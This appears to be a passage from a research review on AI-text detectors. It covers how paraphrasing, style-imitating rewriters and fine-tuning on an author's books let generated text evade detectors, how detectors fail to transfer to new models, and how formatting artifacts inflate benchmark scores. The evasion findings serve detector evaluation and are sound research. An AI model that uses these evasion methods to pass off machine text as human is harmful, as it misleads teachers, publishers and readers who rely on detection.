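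Studies that alter only the generated texts can also overstate a detector's performance. In 39 of Shill and Nandi's 162 combinations of detector and alteration, AUROC rose when they compared altered generated texts with unaltered human ones. None of these gains was significant when the human texts were altered in the same way. For example, paraphrasing the generated texts raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93, but Binoculars also flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts, and its AUROC was 0.81 when both the human and generated texts were paraphrased. Binoculars was partly detecting the paraphraser, so its gain is not evidence that it recognizes machine writing in general.

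Experiments that look for features of generated text that survive alteration are more informative. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) uses a model of writing style that places texts by the same author close together whatever their topic. Its detector compares a new text with 100 examples of unaltered generated text. Across several kinds of alteration to Reddit-style comments, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT. A control that used the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style averaged 0.73, so the examples alone do not explain the result. Even training the generators against the style detector itself lowered its AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.96.

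Common alterations can remove the cues that zero-shot detectors use while leaving much of a model's style intact. However, in Rivera Soto and colleagues' main experiment, the detector had examples from the same models that wrote the comments, so it may have recognised those models rather than machine writing in general. They report that the method also worked with examples from other models, which suggests that some of the style is shared. They also built a rewriter that imitates individual people, and its output evaded every detector when texts were judged one at a time. With enough texts from the same source, detectors could again separate human and machine text, which is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem.

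The result hardest to reconcile with a general difference comes from Wang and colleagues' test on prose by US federal agencies. A language model rewrote each human passage with the same content in a deliberately stereotyped machine style. Because the rewrites start from human texts, whether they count as AI text depends partly on the definition. For 38 passages rewritten by 2026 models, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both usually rated the person's passage as more machine-like. Removing line breaks lowered both AUROCs further, so formatting was not the cause. The rewrites may have been hard to detect because they kept the names, figures and facts that a person had chosen, which are hard to predict even when the wording around them is formulaic.

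Jev, a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities, could still often tell the human and generated passages apart. When Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced each text, its AUROC was 0.94 on all 92 passages and 0.86 after another model had rewritten the generated versions. It also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI at a threshold of 0.5.

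## Whether detection carries over to unfamiliar models and styles

A detector that has learned a general difference between human and machine writing should also catch undisguised text from models or in styles missing from its training data. The earliest evidence was discouraging. OpenAI's 2019 classifier, trained on top-k samples from GPT-2, did no better than chance on plain samples from the same model.

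Developers have since widened their training sets to include text from many models and many types of writing. This helps most with the kind of text most common in those sets, which for commercial detectors seems to be chatbot answers. For instance, Emi and Spero's mirror prompts ask for a review or an essay, as a chatbot user would.

### Base models and the chatbots built from them

A chatbot and its base model are a natural pair for testing detectors, because both are machines and share most of their training.

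Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used such pairs, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They collected 100 human texts of each of five types (scientific abstracts, news, fiction, opinion pieces and student essays) and cut each one after its first 75 to 100 tokens. A base model and its post-trained counterpart then each continued the text at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, and removed the shared opening before scoring.

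| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Machines wrote all of this text, so if Pangram's 98.5% reflected machine authorship, the other figure should be about as high. A cautious threshold can't explain the gap, since Pangram caught nearly all of the chatbots' text at the same threshold. All of the other detectors except Fast-DetectGPT also flagged text from the post-trained models more often, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged more human text than the others did.

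Some of the gap could come from the prompts, because Anand and colleagues prompted the two kinds of model differently. They gave each base model the human opening to continue, but gave each chatbot an instruction, such as a request for a news article on the same events, along with the words it had to begin with. When they gave three of the chatbots the raw opening too, detection rates were still 51, 31 and 90 percentage points higher than for the matching base models. However, the 31 points for the Qwen pair are far fewer than the 89 that separate Pangram's two overall rates. The control is also flawed, because chatbots write noticeably worse when made to continue raw text.

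The 9.2% estimate also applies only to base-model texts that passed a screening. Base models sometimes drift into repetition or nonsense, so the researchers had another language model remove such continuations. Unscreened output might pass as human more or less often, depending on how detectors treat rambling text.

One possible defense of the detectors is that good base-model text is so close to human writing that there is little for them to detect. Another measurement by Anand and colleagues bears on this. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a 3.5-terabyte collection of text, most of it from before 2023. They then averaged the run lengths. For example, a five-word sentence that appears in full in the collection has runs of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 words, so it scores 3.

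| Type of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Student essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

For every type of text, the base models' average is closer to the chatbots' average than to the human one, yet Pangram and GPTZero grouped base-model text with human writing. The human averages are probably too high for a fair comparison, because the collection includes some of the same sources as the human texts, such as the essay website. The table is therefore better evidence that post-training moves text away from ordinary writing than that base-model text is far from it.

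Earlier results are more favorable to detection. GPT-2 and GROVER had no chatbot-style post-training, and in 2019 detectors trained on their output identified it with more than 90% accuracy. Newer base models write better, so their text is probably harder to detect. The old classifiers can also fail on chatbot text, and the one that Jabarian and Imas tested was useless on it.

Anand and colleagues also found that most of the chatbots' text became much harder to detect when they suppressed one component of the difference between the two models' internal activations. This suggests that detectors respond to something that post-training adds.

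### Chatbots trained on one author's books

Training a chatbot on a writer's books does much more to hide its text from detectors than asking it to imitate the writer, which does little. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two approaches. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed detailed instructions and examples to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes worked from the same instructions.

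Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the excerpts by the human writers. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted imitations and none of the fine-tuned ones. The threshold was a strict 0.9, and a lower one might have caught a few more of the fine-tuned excerpts. The prompted excerpts came from all three chatbots and the fine-tuned ones only from ChatGPT, but Pangram's 94-point gap is too large for that difference to explain.

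The study also had readers choose between human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. Readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts to the prompted imitations, but they preferred the fine-tuned imitations to the human excerpts, by a wide margin for closeness to the author's style and a narrower one for quality. Among the prompted imitations, these readers tended to like a text less when its Pangram score was higher. Measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, they accounted for about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

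Pangram therefore responds partly to habits that expert readers also notice and dislike, and these habits can disappear even when a machine writes every sentence. This result counts more strongly against a general difference than the base-model result does, because base models are research tools that few people use to write essays, whereas these excerpts came from a commercial chatbot given some extra training on a few books.

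### Scores that reverse

When detectors misjudge unfamiliar text, they usually just become worse at telling human writing from machine writing. But when a machine imitates a particular author, some zero-shot detectors rate the author's own writing as more machine-like than the imitation.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, built a benchmark called StyloBench to test this. Its literary half uses passages by seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Plato and Mark Twain. The researchers trained three base models further on each author's books, then had the models continue 1,000 other passages by that author from the first 30 tokens of each. For the other half, four large chatbots saw one to three posts by a blogger and continued another post in the same style. The researchers ran the same detectors on StyloBench and, for comparison, on M4,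 an existing collection of ordinary generated text.

The table gives the AUROC of two zero-shot detectors.

| Test texts | Model that wrote them | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | ChatGPT | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| | Cohere | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| | BLOOMZ | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Blog imitations | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.77 |
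| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Literary imitations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| | Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fast-DetectGPT was already unreliable on ordinary text by some models, so the figure of 0.99 overstates its accuracy. Its AUROC of 0.55 on BLOOMZ is close to guessing, which suggests that the feature it relies on is missing from that text. On the literary passages its AUROC was 0.09, meaning that it scored the author's own passage as more machine-like than the imitation in about 91% of pairs. Noise can't produce an AUROC that low on thousands of passages. The detector's scores must track authorship closely, but in the wrong direction.

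The Qwen3 imitations were still easy to separate from human text, so the failure can't be explained by the two having become too similar. Reversing Fast-DetectGPT's scores would give an AUROC of 0.91 on the imitations, but only 0.01 on ChatGPT's ordinary text. No threshold fixes this, and a user can't tell from a single score which direction to read it. Fast-DetectGPT was therefore measuring something other than machine authorship, a property associated with machine text in one setting and human text in another. Entropy, another zero-shot score, moved the opposite way, from 0.26 on ChatGPT's ordinary text to 0.76 on the Qwen3 imitations.

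Gao and colleagues traced the reversal to a change in what distinguishes generated text from human text. They trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal activations to tell ordinary human text from passages by Austen. It scored ordinary generated text as more ordinary than human text, and imitations of Austen as more like Austen than her own passages.

They then searched the activations for the property that reverses most strongly. For each candidate property, which assigns every text a number, they measured the average gap between machine and human text in ordinary writing and in imitations, then multiplied the two gaps. If generated text is 2 points higher in ordinary writing and 3 points lower in imitations, the product is −6. They looked for the property that made the sum of these products over many sets of texts as negative as possible. Such a search will find something that reverses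 in almost any data, so finding this property proves little by itself. But when the researchers built artificial texts that differed only in this property, a detector's results on them predicted how much its AUROC would change on imitations, with a correlation of about 0.85. The test covered seven detectors, several of which compute nearly the same thing.

The reversal may also have simpler explanations. The books of Austen and Dickens are widely available on the web, so the originals may be unusually predictable to the language model behind a detector. That can't fully explain the reversal, because all three literary generators were compared with the same human passages, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC still ranged from 0.33 to 0.09. The literary generators were also base models. Plain sampling from a base model can produce text more surprising than human writing, as Holtzman and colleagues found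 with GPT-2, and this may contribute as much to the reversal as the imitation of style does. But chatbot text can also cause a reversal. The AUROC of Lastde, another zero-shot detector, fell from 0.97 on ChatGPT's ordinary text to 0.07 on GPT-4o's blog imitations.

All seven detectors in this comparison are zero-shot, so the results are not evidence that Pangram or GPTZero would reverse. Trained classifiers have so far failed either by missing unfamiliar machine text, such as the output of base models, or by flagging nearly everything.

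### Chatbots newer than the detector

Different chatbots' writing has many features in common, so a detector trained on text from last year's models might still catch text from this year's. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested this in *Hitting a Moving Target* using GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. They had GPT-5.4 and several older models summarise each of 100 human-written abstracts from 2010, then write a new abstract from the summary. The detector Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human, but it was nearly perfect on the older models' abstracts and made no mistakes on the human ones.

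In May, Pangram released version 3.3.2, which did much better on GPT-5.4's abstracts. Ren and colleagues presume that the company had added labelled GPT-5.4 text to its training data, which fits Pangram's own account of version 3.3.

However, at about the time of the first test, Pangram had reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. The gap between 34% and 99.5% is too large to be due to chance on 100 abstracts, so the two tests must have used different sorts of text. Ren and colleagues suggest that length may matter, or that their prompt and subject lay outside Pangram's training data. If so, the unfamiliar model was only part of the problem, but it must have been part of it, because Pangram caught the texts that older models produced from the same prompt and abstracts.

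Ren and colleagues also trained small detectors on single sentences from abstracts, a separate one for each of five language models. A detector nearly always caught at least 89% of the sentences by the model whose sentences it was trained on. One trained on Llama 3.3's sentences caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A detector that reads whole essays would probably carry over better, because a single sentence offers few cues.

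Detectors transferred better between models from the same family, as a similar experiment with five Gemini models showed. Among the original five models, they also transferred better between models that wrote more similarly. The researchers measured similarity by how often a simple classifier confused two models' sentences, and this measure had a correlation of 0.755 with how well detectors transferred. That correlation comes from only ten pairs of models, and GPT-5.5 fitted the pattern badly. Its sentences overlapped with those of Llama and Gemini on a two-dimensional map, yet detectors transferred poorly between GPT-5.5 and the others.

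These failures can occur even when human and machine text don't overlap. Suppose that, in the training data, generated sentences are both more formal and more uniform in length than human ones. A classifier could separate the classes perfectly with either cue. If the next model varies its sentence length but stays formal, a detector that learned formality still works, but one that learned length fails. Ren and colleagues prove more generally that many classifiers can score perfectly on the training data, and that some of them fail on the next model.

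### Which differences predict transfer

To find out which cues detectors learn, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained detectors on 168 combinations of language model, prompting method and type of text, with two different encoders. They first removed headings, list markers and stock chatbot openings, so leftover formatting is unlikely to explain the results. Each detector was nearly perfect on texts like those it was trained on. Accuracy fell when the model, the prompt or the type of text changed, and a change in the type of text reduced it most. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles. Those trained on text by Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text by Llama.

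The researchers then measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of verbs in the past tense, and computed how the contrast between human and generated text changed from training to testing:

shift = (human − generated, in training texts) − (human − generated, in test texts)

Suppose that past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in the human training texts and 4% in the generated ones. If the figures in the test texts are 6% and 7%, the contrast has gone from +2 to −1, a shift of 3 points. A detector might have learned to treat a shortage of past tenses as a sign of machine writing, but in the test texts that shortage would indicate human writing, a reversal much like the one Fast-DetectGPT showed on the literary imitations.

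For transfer between language models, the shift in past-tense verbs predicted accuracy best with one encoder (correlation 0.416), and the frequency of the pronoun "it" predicted it best with the other (0.385). These correlations mean that each feature accounts for only about 15% to 17% of the variation in accuracy. The pronoun's correlation was weaker with the first encoder (0.236), so the two encoders seem to have learned different cues from the same texts.

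Accuracy fell furthest in transfer between types of text, where no feature remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 80 of them. Some narrower comparisons gave correlations above 0.7. For example, the share of short sentences predicted how well detectors worked on new prompts for Llama's product reviews. But each of these correlations is the strongest among 80 features and is based on only 36 results, so chance must have inflated some of them. The findings are also only correlational, since nobody tested whether changing the tenses in a text would change a detector's verdict.

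If these classifiers had all found one general difference, the same few features should have mattered for both encoders and for every kind of change, but they didn't. The classifiers could still share a cue that the 80 features don't measure, since those features cover only surface grammar.

### Detectors that have seen the missing text

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that a detector trained on text from base models does well on it. So detectors that miss this text can't be failing only because it is indistinguishable from human writing.

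Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, starts from the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model (GPT-2 by default) assigns to it. DivEye computes nine statistics that describe how surprisal is distributed over a text and how it changes from one token to the next. If three successive tokens have surprisals of 2, 6 and 1, the changes are +4 and −5, and the change between those two is −9. They expect surprisal to vary more in human writing, because people mix routine phrases with unexpected ones. They train a small classifier on labelled texts to combine the nine statistics, so DivEye is a supervised detector even though its features come from a zero-shot method.

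The test of base models used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. DivEye was trained on three quarters of the texts by eight versions, both base and post-trained, along with human texts. On the remaining quarter, it was 97.33% accurate on the base version and 100% accurate on some of the post-trained ones. The base version was still the hardest to detect, but only by a small margin. With a dataset of 600 texts, the held-out quarter would be 150 texts, and 97.33% would mean 146 were classified correctly.

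DivEye might not have caught the texts that Pangram missed. Basani and Chen varied the temperature and top-p, and some settings restrict the choice of tokens, which makes text easier to detect. DivEye had been trained on text from the same model it was tested on. Its false positive rate can also be high. On the MAGE collection, it identified 83% of the generated texts but flagged 26% of the human ones as generated.

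DivEye carried over to new models better than the zero-shot methods did. On MAGE texts by BLOOM-7B, which the researchers had left out of DivEye's training, its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.71 for Binoculars and 0.54 for Fast-DetectGPT. That was only slightly below its 0.88 on a mixed test with familiar models. A version trained only on MAGE also detected 20 of 21 abstracts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released after MAGE's texts.

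DivEye also flagged almost all of 500 random sequences as generated, whereas Binoculars had scored random tokens as confidently human. A general detector should flag such sequences, since no person would write them, but this was only one kind of nonsense, and DivEye may have classified it correctly by luck.

Ren and colleagues went further and did without labelled machine text from the new model. Their method, a form of test-time adaptation, works as follows:

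1. Collect texts that are known to be human.
2. Collect an unlabelled batch of incoming texts, some by people and some by the unfamiliar model.
3. Train a classifier to call all the known human texts human, and as few of the unlabelled texts as possible.

The unlabelled human texts resemble the known ones, so the classifier cannot label them machine-written without breaking the rule about known human texts. It can only label the machine's texts that way. This method caught about as many sentences by unfamiliar models as a detector trained on labelled examples from the same model, and sometimes more. That is strong evidence that the earlier failures came from where the detectors had learned to draw the boundary, not from overlap between human and machine text.

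However, the method draws a new boundary around known human writing for each batch, rather than learning general features of machine writing that could carry over from one model to the next. Text by any person who writes unlike the known sample may fall outside that boundary.

Human writing changes over time, even within a single type of text. Detectors that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 86% of that year's human sentences but only 73% of those from 2020, years before chatbots could have influenced the writing.

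### Chatbot style, or whatever the training set contained

These results may mean that today's commercial detectors have learned to recognize a chatbot style. Base models lack that style, and training a chatbot on a novelist's books removes it, which would explain why text from both passes as human. This reading fits the idea that chatbots from different companies have similar habits because their raters have similar preferences.

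But if all chatbots shared a single style, detection should have carried over fully from one to the next, and it did so only in part. Pangram 3.2 classified most abstracts by GPT-5.4, a post-trained chatbot, as human. Small detectors trained on Llama's output missed nearly half of another chatbot's sentences. Detectors evidently learn to recognize a mixture of writing habits, some widespread and some specific to one family of models.

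The other reading, which accounts for more of the evidence, is that a detector learns whatever separates the machine texts in its training set from the human ones. Classifiers from 2019, trained on base-model text, failed on chatbots, and commercial detectors trained on chatbot text missed base models. DivEye was trained on both kinds and caught both, and Pangram's detection of GPT-5.4 appears to have improved after retraining. A detector would then learn chatbot style when most of its machine examples come from chatbots. This reading also implies that Pangram would catch fine-tuned imitations of authors if the company trained it on enough of them, though it might then mistake more human literary prose for machine text. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test the effect of such training.

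Neither reading excludes a general difference that existing detectors have missed. DivEye's success on an unfamiliar model is the best evidence in these studies for such a difference, and Smirnov's proposal that detectors transfer a sensitivity to typicality would give it a mechanism. However, the StyloBench reversals show that predictability does not always separate human and machine text in the same direction. A harder test would be to train a detector on base models from several families and try it on one from a family left out, with human continuations of the same openings and a false positive rate fixed beforehand. If the detector caught most of that model's text, the case for a difference common to all machine writing would be much stronger.

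## Formatting and other flaws in training data that detectors pick up

The features a detector uses depend partly on how researchers assembled its training set. They usually collect the human text from websites or document archives and the generated text directly from a language model, so the collection process can leave traces that appear in only one of the two.

### A classifier that ignores the words

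Voznyuk and Grabovoy, who found the double-space rule, checked ten sets of English scientific texts from six published collections. They described each document with 27 numbers, such as average word length, average sentence length, and the rates of digits, capital letters and line breaks, but did not record which words it contained. They then classified the texts with a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

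This simple probe had a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997. On the three sets that contain abstracts from arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints, it scored at least 0.951, while the best of three real detectors reached 0.868.

To find out how much of this came from formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy replaced every line break and run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a classifier that used only the rates of those four features.

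| Set of texts | Probe's macro-F1, original | Probe's macro-F1, formatting removed | AUROC, formatting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4 arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2 computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
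| CHEAT computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The human arXiv abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, a leftover from 80-column screens. The language models returned each abstract as one block, with a median line of about 480 characters. In the SemEval set, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with 2% of the generated ones. On equal numbers of human and generated abstracts, a rule that labels a text human if it has a double space would be right about 99% of the time.

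SemEval-2024 built on M4, and COLING-2025 built on SemEval-2024, so each collection reused human texts from the one before. By 2025 the difference in double spaces had disappeared, but 91% of the human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the generated ones. In IDMGSP the difference is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the generated introductions and none of the human ones.

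Formatting does not account for all of the separation between human and machine text. A classifier that saw only the frequencies of words and word pairs still scored 0.88 to 0.92 on the arXiv abstracts, and at least 0.99 on GPABench2 and CHEAT. On those two collections, the probe's most useful feature was average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference in style.

### Re-wrapping lines without changing a word

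A cue in a benchmark matters only if detectors use it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of generated texts and scored them again:

1. Measure how the human texts in a set are formatted: the line lengths, and how often double spaces, curly quotes and long dashes occur. Do the same for the generated texts.
2. Strip the formatting from a generated text.
3. Make one copy with the formatting typical of the human texts.
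4. Make another copy with the formatting typical of the generated texts. This is the placebo, which shows how much a detector's verdict changes after any edit of this kind.
5. Check that the letters and digits are identical in all versions, then score them.

They report two results. The first is the share of correct decisions reversed, which covers only the generated texts that the detector originally caught. It is the share of these texts labelled human after the human formatting, minus the share labelled human after the placebo, which is machine formatting. The second is the score shift, which covers all generated texts. It is the average score with machine formatting minus the average score with human formatting. A text that scores 0.90 with machine formatting and 0.60 with human formatting has a shift of 0.30, although its label does not change at a threshold of 0.5.

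Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors that had not been trained on these benchmarks. The HC3 detector is a RoBERTa classifier trained on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser. The table gives the ranges over the three sets of arXiv abstracts.

| Detector | Generated abstracts caught before the edit | Correct decisions reversed, beyond the placebo | Score shift, all generated abstracts |
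|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32% to 44% | 42% to 58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38% to 51% | 23% to 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23% to 33% | 5% to 18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The paper's abstract reports that 20–27% of correct decisions were reversed, but the results show that this range is the shift in the HC3 detector's score. The larger percentages apply to only a few texts. The HC3 detector caught 183 of 500 M4 abstracts, and the human line breaks reversed about 106 more of those detections than the placebo did.

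RADAR's average score hardly moved, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it does not rely on formatting. Its few reversals are compatible with this, because the count covers only texts that RADAR had caught, which can only change to "human", and leaves out any missed text whose score rose.

IDMGSP is a good check because its line breaks are in the generated texts, so the placebo should reverse more decisions than the human formatting. The placebo reversed 42% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, and the human formatting reversed 8%. On CHEAT, where human and generated texts are formatted alike, the score shift was about zero.

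The HC3 and GPT-2 detectors treated wrapped lines as a sign of a human author, but did not treat unwrapped lines as a sign of a machine. Giving correctly classified human texts the machine formatting changed at most 2% of any detector's verdicts. All three detectors labelled over 95% of the human texts correctly while missing many generated ones, so most human texts probably scored so far below the threshold that losing one cue would not change the verdict. This is a simpler explanation than Wolff and Wolff's idea that detectors call a text human by default, which the result also seems to fit.

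### When the cue disappears

RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks, while that of DeBERTa, a similar encoder, discards them and merges runs of spaces. After training on the same arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 and DeBERTa between 0.69 and 0.77, about the same as the probe without formatting. A leaderboard based on these abstracts would rank RoBERTa far ahead for a reason unrelated to authorship.

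RoBERTa's advantage vanished on other data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy took the versions trained on arXiv abstracts and tested them on four benchmarks without the line-break cue. The macro-F1 was 0.333 on every one, which is what a detector scores if it gives all texts the same label. When they removed the formatting from the training texts and trained again, the average on the four benchmarks rose to 0.652, while the score on the arXiv abstracts fell by about 0.23. The improvement was large, but the detector was still poor, and its result ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 depending on which set of abstracts it had trained on.

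Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried another remedy, giving less weight in training to texts that the 27-number probe classified easily, but it failed. If the probe was 99% sure of the right label, the text's weight before rescaling was 0.01. The probe was that sure about nearly all the arXiv abstracts, so almost none of them carried much weight. On the SemEval set, the detector ended up giving every text the same label.

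Flaws in a dataset do not always affect the scores much. M4 stores each human abstract about five times, once for each language model that wrote a counterpart, so its 15,000 human abstracts include only about 3,000 distinct ones. Copies of one abstract can end up in both the training and test sets, which should make the test too easy. But when Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies of each abstract in the same set, average scores across the ten sets fell by only about 0.005.

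The re-wrapping reversed more of the HC3 detector's decisions on sets where the probe scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over the ten sets. But the probe's score on a set did not predict how badly a detector trained on that set would do elsewhere. Formatting flaws are one of several causes of poor transfer.

### Stray marks in disaster posts

In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) found a similar flaw in their own carefully built dataset. They matched 3,000 human social media posts about disasters with posts that a language model wrote from the same facts. Existing detectors did little better than chance on these short texts, and often worse. A detector whose final layer they trained on disaster posts reached an AUROC of 0.733 on this comparison.

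Zhou and Zhan then inspected their own data. During cleaning, they had removed account names that appeared only in the generated posts, which left a retweet marker with no name after it. This stray marker was in 10.8% of the generated posts and in none of the human ones. Human posts also contained more hashtags and far more mentions of other accounts. A classifier that used only seven such surface features reached an AUROC of 0.784, higher than the trained detector's 0.733. After they removed these differences, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.594, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

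The test posts came from different disasters than the training posts, a standard precaution against memorised details. This didn't expose the flaw, presumably because the generated posts for every disaster had gone through the same cleaning procedure.

### Which features drive a verdict

These studies started from a suspected cue, while *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* starts from the detector's verdicts and uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose a detector scores a text 0.5 with no information, 0.7 given only that the text is one paragraph long, 0.6 given only that it compresses well, and 0.9 given both. Paragraph count adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after compression, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.25. Compression gets 0.15 by the same method, and together they account for the rise of 0.4.

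The researchers trained detectors with 30 linguistic features on two competition datasets, PAN CLEF 2025 and COLING 2025. On PAN CLEF, the most important feature was the diversity of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well a text compresses. The researchers argue that a detector that had learned to recognize machine authorship would have used the same features on both datasets.

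One detector trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 0.97 on that dataset but 0.67 on COLING, while detectors trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING. The training dataset also affected which models' texts detectors missed. The best detector trained on PAN CLEF missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best one trained on COLING missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

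The detector's errors on COLING show the effect of paragraph count. It caught 6,141 of the 6,280 generated test texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, or 74%. Its F1 for the generated class was still 0.81. The human texts it correctly identified as human had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the generated texts it caught.

The study counts every non-empty line as a paragraph. A 200-word abstract wrapped at 76 characters would therefore count as roughly 17 paragraphs, so the feature may partly measure the line wrapping that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in COLING's abstracts.

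The comparison between datasets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers seem to have computed part-of-speech diversity differently for each one. The study defines this feature as an entropy, which cannot exceed about 5.6 bits for 50 categories, but it reports averages of about 2.3 for PAN CLEF and 12 for COLING. A difference in calculation could by itself change the feature's importance and hurt transfer between the datasets. The human texts also differ in kind, since many of PAN CLEF's are fiction and COLING's come from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

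### Looking inside a neural detector

SHAP is easiest to read when people have defined the features in advance, but a neural detector forms its own. Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a single number usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original list from it. Its training minimises

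(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the longer list)

where λ sets how strongly to discourage non-zero entries. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, which researchers call a feature.

*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) applies existing autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with no special training in detection. Several features, which responded to qualities such as wordy introductions, repetition and formality, separated human from generated text across many topics and recent models. Others worked in only one area, such as a feature that responded to excessive detail in texts about finance. Two of the most general features did worse than chance on text from some older models.

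The labels given to such features are uncertain. Kuznetsov and colleagues link one feature to assertive claims, while a public catalogue of Gemma's features describes it as responding to keywords related to diabetes.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an actual detector, which they had made by fine-tuning Gemma. They trained autoencoders at four depths of the network and had a language model describe each feature in at most 20 words after seeing example texts. They tested each description by having a model use it to guess how strongly the feature would respond to 50 texts, and kept only features for which the guesses correlated well with the real responses. A simple classifier added up the contributions of the remaining features, so an auditor can see which features produced each verdict.

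The researchers suspected a flaw in the data because their detectors scored almost perfectly on peer reviews from machine learning conferences. These are some of the features that mattered most, with the number of reviews containing each.

| Feature | Counts towards | Human reviews | Generated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | generated (GPT-4o) | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | generated (GPT-4o) | 15,012 | 92,929 |
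| The word "thorough" | generated (Llama) | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | generated (Llama) | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | human | 45,779 | 30 |

In COLING's mixed texts, the opening "As an AI language model" was a strong sign of machine writing. Signs of human writing included contractions, line breaks, Reddit acronyms and a placeholder for a web link. Some of these indicate which website a text came from rather than whether a person wrote it.

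The descriptions are not always enough for an audit. In one of the COLING detectors, a feature described as the phrase "such as" pushes the score towards "generated", while another with nearly the same description pushes it more strongly towards "human". Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are often too broad, and an informal check of some of them found about half to be exact. They also had a model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time, and compared the change in the score with the change their classifier predicted. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING, so the peer-review list is more reliable.

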